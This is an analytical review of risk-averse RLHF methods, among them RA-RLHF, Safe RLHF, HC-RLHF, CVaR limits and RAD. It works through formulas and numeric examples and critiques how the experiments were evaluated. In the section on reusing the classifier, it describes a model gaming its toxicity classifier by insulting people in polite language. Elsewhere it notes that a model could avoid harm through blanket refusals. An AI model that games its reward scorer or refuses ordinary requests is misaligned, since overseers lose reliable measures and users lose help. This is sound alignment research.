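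The expected trade-off appears most clearly on film reviews, but the evidence for it is weak. Training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 raises the score of the worst 20% from 0.29 to 0.66 and lowers that of the worst 80% from 0.89 to 0.79. The standard deviation across seeds is about 0.25, so with five seeds the drop of 0.10 is well under one standard error. The 0.89 is also one of the scores that can't be right. Even if the 13 completions that join the tail between 60% and 80% all had a perfect score of 1, the average could reach only 0.77, which is below the 0.79 of the model trained at 0.1, so there would be no trade-off. Only the models trained at 0.1 and 0.3 pass this check on film reviews, and training at 0.1 instead of 0.3 lowers the score of the worst 80% by only 0.04.

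### What the missing RLHF baseline leaves open

Liu and colleagues did not include a model trained at α = 1, which would be ordinary RLHF. The nearest substitute is α = 0.9, which drops the best tenth of each batch by the end of training. With the schedules of the original review and Jigsaw runs, a model at this setting would train on about 95% of all rollouts, compared with just under 60% for α = 0.1. That is nearly the same data as RLHF uses, but the discarded rollouts are the best examples, and losing them could affect the results.

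Scores on the worst fifth mostly get worse as α rises, so RLHF might score about as badly as the model trained at 0.9. But if the 0.9 runs were unusually poor, RLHF could do much better, and the benefit of risk aversion would be smaller than it appears in the table. There are also no KL figures for these tests. A fair RLHF baseline would need several values of β and training to convergence, since a more aggressive method would look good against an undertrained model.

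### Training and testing with the same classifier

Both groups use the same classifier to train their models and to produce the main test scores. Chaudhary and colleagues note that toxic-bert has an AUC of 0.98 on the Kaggle toxicity task, meaning it ranks a random toxic comment above a random harmless one 98% of the time. People wrote those comments without regard to the classifier, so the AUC doesn't show how well toxic-bert judges text from a model trained to raise its scores.

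Such a model can improve its score by avoiding swearwords while still insulting people in polite language. Those insults would score well, so they would stay out of the tail in training and in testing. A harmless sentence that the classifier wrongly scores as toxic would enter the tail, so training would discourage it and the test score would improve.

Errors are especially common among the lowest scores, because some completions score that low partly through the classifier's mistakes. Suppose toxic-bert agrees with people as well as Perspective did on GPT-2 text, with a correlation of 0.65, and that both sets of ratings follow a joint normal distribution. The worst fifth by classifier score would average 1.4 standard deviations below the classifier's mean, but only 0.9 below the mean of people's ratings. About a third of the gap in classifier scores would therefore be error.

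Reusing the classifier doesn't automatically favour RA-RLHF over RLHF, since both train on the same scores. But the method that changes the model more has more opportunity to exploit the classifier's mistakes, and RA-RLHF concentrates on the part of the distribution where those mistakes are most common. For RealToxicityPrompts, Chaudhary and colleagues could easily have checked for this by rescoring the completions with Perspective, whose scores they had already used to sort the prompts. A stricter test would select the worst completions with one classifier and score them with another, so that the same error couldn't affect both steps.

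Liu and colleagues say that their separate judge, the language model Gemma 4, provides evidence that the improvement isn't tied only to the training classifier. This evidence is convincing for the comparison with the untrained model, which almost never won on toxicity or harmful requests. But it doesn't isolate the effect of risk aversion, because Gemma compared each alternative only with the risk-conditioned model. On every task, the "best of five" RA-RLHF models at α = 0.2 was the one trained at 0.1, so Gemma never compared that cautious model with the one trained at 0.9, or either with ordinary RLHF. A win rate also doesn't measure how much worse the losing response was. A more direct test would have Gemma or human raters score many completions per prompt from all three models, then compare the average scores of the worst fifth.

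## Should the tail of harm be the objective or a limit?

RA-RLHF trains on a single score for harm, so its objective doesn't reward useful answers. The main alternative is to maximise helpfulness and put a limit on harm. Safe RLHF brought this approach to language models in 2023, but it limits average harm, so a model can meet the limit and still occasionally produce very harmful outputs. Later methods tighten the limit. In the most direct test of a tail-weighted limit, the worst harm fell further than it did with Safe RLHF, but the model became less helpful.

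### What a harm score leaves out

The only pressure towards good writing in RA-RLHF is the KL penalty, which Chaudhary and colleagues treat as their measure of language quality. After the prefix "The council met on Tuesday and", a toxicity classifier would score "it was fine" about as well as an informative continuation. The lack of any other pressure towards good writing matters little when a model is continuing web text, because nobody has asked it for anything, but it matters much more for an assistant, which could avoid nearly all harm by refusing every request.

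The evaluation of the risk-conditioned model has the same gap. Liu and colleagues score the Safe-RLHF task only by harm, so a high score could come from careful answers or from blanket refusals.

If rare extremes matter for harm and the average matters for helpfulness, the two need separate scores. If a developer added them together and took the CVaR of the sum, the worst fifth of responses would mix harmful replies with merely useless ones, and training would treat a poor recipe and instructions for making poison as the same kind of failure.

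### Safe RLHF and the price of harm

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) asked crowdworkers to rank responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. When a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer ranks higher for helpfulness, but a refusal ranks higher for harmlessness. The researchers trained a reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness rankings. A higher C means more harm, so CVaR in this section is the mean of the highest costs. Crowdworkers also labelled each response safe or unsafe, and the researchers trained C to give safe responses negative costs and unsafe ones positive costs.

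Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most 0. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that for every text a model might produce, so Dai and colleagues limited the average instead:

maximise E[R] subject to E[C] + d ≤ 0

Here d is a setting that adjusts how strict the limit is. They solve the problem with a Lagrangian, which gives harm a price, λ:

max over π of min over λ ≥ 0 of { E[R] − λ·(E[C] + d) }

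Training alternates between updating the model and updating λ, the weight on harm relative to helpfulness. λ rises when the average harm score is over the limit and falls when it is under. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), an extension to multimodal models, changes ln λ at each step by a learning rate times λ times the current average harm score minus the limit, with this difference estimated by a moving average.

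Suppose a prompt has two possible replies. A detailed one has R = 3 and C = 4, and a cautious one has R = 1 and C = −2. Their combined scores are 3 − 4λ and 1 + 2λ, so training favors the detailed reply when λ is below 1/3 and the cautious one when it is above. With d = 0 and no KL penalty, the highest-reward model within the limit gives the detailed, harmful reply a third of the time, which makes the average cost exactly 0. If harmful replies are also more helpful, training under a limit on average cost produces them as often as the limit allows.

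After three rounds of Safe RLHF training, the share of Alpaca-7B's responses that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human raters also found the model more helpful. The limit on harm doesn't account for all of the improvement, because from the second round on the researchers also added prompts that had drawn harmful responses from earlier versions.

Dai and colleagues also trained models on R − νC with seven fixed weights ν from 0.01 to 100. Very high and very low weights sacrificed one goal for the other, and even the moderate weights of 1 and 2 did worse than Safe RLHF. In theory, the right fixed weight should do as well as Safe RLHF. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) shows that, under mild conditions, the model that scores best within the limit after the KL penalty also scores best on R − λC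 after the same penalty, if λ is chosen correctly. The advantage of Safe RLHF therefore probably came from finding a suitable weight or from a better course of training.

The paper's own method, LARA, finds λ by binary search on a small set of prompts and uses it to choose among responses from a frozen model. A developer can therefore change the limit without retraining, but the limit still applies to average cost.

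### How a limit on the average fails

Suppose 99 responses each have a harm cost of −1 and one has a cost of +50. The average cost is −0.49, which meets a limit of 0. The worst 5% are the +50 response and four of the −1 responses, and their average cost is 9.2, which is above that limit.

When the limit applies to the average cost, making safe responses even safer allows more harm in the others. If the harmless responses had a cost of −10 instead of −1, one response in six could have a cost of +50 and the average would still be 0.

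*Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit on the average cost can allow frequent failures even when no cost is negative. For example, if the average can be at most 0.1, just under 10% of cases can still have a cost above 1.

### Greater confidence in the average

A model's average cost on a sample can also be lower than its true average. HC-RLHF, the method of Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, guards against this in four steps:

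1. Set aside some prompts for a final test.
2. Train on the rest under a pessimistic limit, which requires the mean cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation to be at most τ.
3. Use the reserved prompts to calculate an upper confidence bound on the trained model's mean cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

If the test's assumptions hold, the chance of returning a model whose true mean cost exceeds the limit is at most δ, which the user chooses. In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, every model passed the test and none was over the limit. In single runs with strict limits of −9 and −12, HC-RLHF met the limit and Safe RLHF did not. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts and rated HC-RLHF's more helpful in 55% of cases and less helpful in 30%. It rated them more harmless in 46% and less harmless in 29%.

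The guarantee covers only the mean, so the model with 99 costs of −1 and one of +50 would pass the final test. Its costs have a standard deviation of 5.1, and with 4,000 test prompts, the number reserved in one of the experiments, the upper bound on its mean cost would be about −0.39. The training limit is stricter, and with the published settings this model would fail it unless each batch held more than 8,000 responses. Training therefore discourages a long tail even though the test does not. But the standard deviation also rises when a few responses are unusually harmless, so it is a crude measure of tail risk.

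The guarantee can fail when harm is rare and the test set is small. If the one bad response scored +150, the true average would be 0.51, which is over the limit. But 37% of tests with 100 responses would contain no bad response, so the model would pass much more often than the 10% the guarantee allows. The test assumes the sample average is roughly normally distributed, which is reasonable for 4,000 responses but not for 100 with a tail like this.

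### A limit on CVaR

A developer can apply the limit to the tail directly. For costs, the threshold formula becomes

CVaR_α(C) = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)₊]/α }

Requiring this to be at most τ, and giving the limit a price λ, changes the score of each response to

R − (λ/α)·(C − η)₊

Training then scores responses with costs below η only on helpfulness, and penalises the rest for every unit of cost above η. Very safe responses therefore cannot offset harmful ones. With α = 0.05 and a limit of 0, the model with one cost of +50 would exceed the limit, because its CVaR is 9.2.

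Entesari and Fazlyab set a limit on the tail, although in supervised fine-tuning rather than RLHF. They want a model to stay safe when it is fine-tuned on a new task. They take 5,000 prompts with known safe replies and measure Z, the drop in each reply's log-probability since fine-tuning began. They aim for Z to exceed the threshold τ on at most a fraction α of the prompts, which is a limit on VaR.

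A count of violations gives no useful gradient, so they replace it with a ramp of slope b:

mean of max(1 + b·(Z − τ), 0) ≤ α

The ramp is never lower than the count, so meeting this condition also meets the original limit. Setting η = τ − 1/b in the threshold formula shows that the condition limits CVaR too, because the mean of Z over the worst fraction α of prompts is at most τ. With the paper's settings of b = 10, τ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the worst 5% of safe replies lose at most 0.1 in log-probability on average, or roughly 10% of their probability.

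Each training step follows the ordinary fine-tuning gradient, changed as little as possible to stay within the limit. Entesari and Fazlyab report better results than existing defences on three tasks with three models, even when half the fine-tuning data was harmful. But small training batches give noisy estimates, so the model can still break the limit. And because the limit applies to a fixed list of safe replies, it doesn't directly bound the harm in text the model generates.

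### Stochastic dominance

Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, aim to improve the whole distribution of costs with RAD, a method based on first-order stochastic dominance. A trained model's costs are stochastically smaller than a reference model's if every quantile is at or below the same quantile for the reference. Equivalently, the trained model is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm.

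CVaR is the average of the quantiles in the tail. If none of the quantiles is higher than the reference's, CVaR can't be higher at any α, so dominance limits it at every risk level at once. The same is true of every spectral risk measure, which is a weighted average of quantiles:

ρ_w(C) = ∫ w(q)·Q(q) dq

Q(q) is the q-quantile of cost. The weights w(q) are never negative, never decrease as q rises, and integrate to 1. Equal weights give the mean, while a weight of 1/α on the worst fraction α and zero elsewhere gives CVaR.

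Full dominance is a demanding requirement, so RAD uses a looser one. It adds up the improvements over the reference and requires a total of at least κ:

∫ w(q)·(Q_ref(q) − Q(q))₊ dq ≥ κ

This condition ignores any quantile that gets worse. Here are two trained models with five equally likely costs each:

| Model | Costs | Mean | CVaR, worst 20% | Improvement, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
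| Reference | −1, 0, 1, 2, 8 | 2 | 8 | – |
| A | −1, −1, 0, 1, 5 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.2 |
| B | −6, −5, −4, −3, 12 | −1.2 | 12 | 4 |

Model A dominates the reference, and Model B does not. But if κ = 2, A fails the condition and B meets it, even though B's worst response is far worse than the reference's.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the fall in a spectral risk measure equals the weighted improvements minus the weighted deteriorations. The risk is therefore guaranteed to fall by κ only if the deteriorations disappear. The researchers say this typically happens near convergence, but the condition doesn't enforce it. CVaR weights help because improvements outside the tail no longer count, so Model B would fail the condition. Removing the cut-off at zero would turn the condition into a plain CVaR limit relative to the reference.

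How strict dominance is also depends on the reference model, since a model can dominate a very harmful reference and still be harmful. Because RAD pools all prompts, a model could improve every quantile overall while getting worse on some prompts.

### Training with optimal transport

Training a model under this condition requires calculating how a change in each quantile affects the total improvement. RAD does this with optimal transport, which finds the way to turn one distribution into another with the smallest total penalty. Here, the penalty for moving from a trained-model cost x to a reference cost y is (y − x)₊. Matching each quantile with its counterpart minimizes the total penalty, which then equals the improvement with all quantiles weighted equally.

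RAD samples responses from both models and computes the quantiles of their costs. It then matches the two cost distributions using the Sinkhorn algorithm, which repeatedly rescales the matching until its totals fit both distributions. A small entropy term makes the matching smooth. The result includes a derivative for each quantile. During training, a response receives a bonus for every quantile at or above its own cost, so the least harmful responses receive the largest bonus. RAD multiplies the bonus by λ, adds it to the KL-penalised reward, and adjusts λ much as Safe RLHF does.

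The exact derivative of a quantile is divided by the density of costs at that quantile, but the published gradient leaves out this division. Costs are usually sparse in the tail, so the omission gives the tail less influence than the exact gradient would.

### Did RAD reduce the tail?

Chittepu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with several weightings, using three seeds for each. They set κ to 10 and gave Safe RLHF a limit of −10, which was comparable because the reference model's average cost was about 0. They used their cost model to classify responses as safe or unsafe, and GPT-4o-mini to compare harmlessness on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts they had not used in training.

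| Weighting | Safe responses | HarmBench wins / losses against Safe RLHF | Helpfulness compared with Safe RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 92% | 38.0% / 39.8% | similar |
| Linear | 94% | 34.2% / 28.9% | lower |
| Power | 96% | 30.4% / 20.7% | similar |
| Exponential | 96% | 28.0% / 19.9% | similar |
| Wang | 96% | 24.7% / 25.5% | similar |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 97% | 28.6% / 24.9% | lower |
| VaR | 88% | 39.6% / 31.8% | lower |

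Safe RLHF produced safe responses 93% of the time, compared with 55% for the reference model. The linear, power, exponential and Wang weightings all emphasise higher costs, but to different degrees.

With equal weights, RAD did no better than Safe RLHF. RAD trains with REINFORCE and Safe RLHF with PPO, so this result suggests that the gains of the other RAD versions came from emphasising the tail rather than from the change of algorithm.

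The CVaR version shows the trade-off that risk aversion should produce. The reported cost differences are on an arbitrary scale, but their ratios are meaningful. Compared with the reference, the CVaR version reduced cost in the worst 10% about 1.7 times as much as Safe RLHF did, but reduced average cost only about nine-tenths as much. Its responses earned a higher reward than Safe RLHF's less than half the time, so the better tail came with some loss of helpfulness.

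Exponential weighting may be the best compromise. It reduced its own spectral risk measure further than Safe RLHF did, with similar helpfulness, and it won more HarmBench comparisons than it lost. Training on VaR worked poorly: results varied widely between seeds, and on average it did no better than Safe RLHF even at the quantile it was trained to lower.

### What a limit requires

A limit on harm needs a second scoring model. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, point out that Safe RLHF trains three models, one to score reward, one to score cost and one to generate the final responses. They reduce this to two by learning directly from preference pairs, but they still limit only the expected cost.

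The limit also needs a threshold with a clear meaning. Dai and colleagues used safety labels to place the boundary between safe and unsafe at a cost of 0. HC-RLHF and RAD train their cost models only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the cost of every response would leave the comparisons unchanged, so a cost of 0 has no fixed meaning. HC-RLHF can therefore guarantee that the average cost is below 0 without guaranteeing that most responses are safe. RAD's condition avoids part of this problem because it measures improvement over a reference, but the percentages of safe responses in the table still depend on where 0 falls on the cost scale.

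Safety labels don't fully solve this. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) note in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that k responses to a prompt provide k labels but k(k − 1)/2 comparisons. The comparisons can outweigh the labels and push a safe response's cost above 0 only because the other responses were safer. They also found that Safe RLHF's cost model reacts to keywords. When a reply told a novelist to call a locksmith instead of picking a lock, the model rated it unsafe. A tail limit, like a tail objective, would magnify such mistakes.

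RA-RLHF doesn't need the second model or the threshold, though a developer still has to choose α. This simplicity suits a model that only continues text, where toxicity is the main concern. For an assistant, a single harm score can't distinguish a careful answer from a needless refusal, so a limit on the tail of harm is the better choice if the cost model is reliable. The experiments don't yet compare the two approaches directly. RAD's baselines don't include RA-RLHF, and Liu and colleagues don't compare their model with Safe RLHF or RAD. A fair test would measure the CVaR of harm for each method at the same level of helpfulness.
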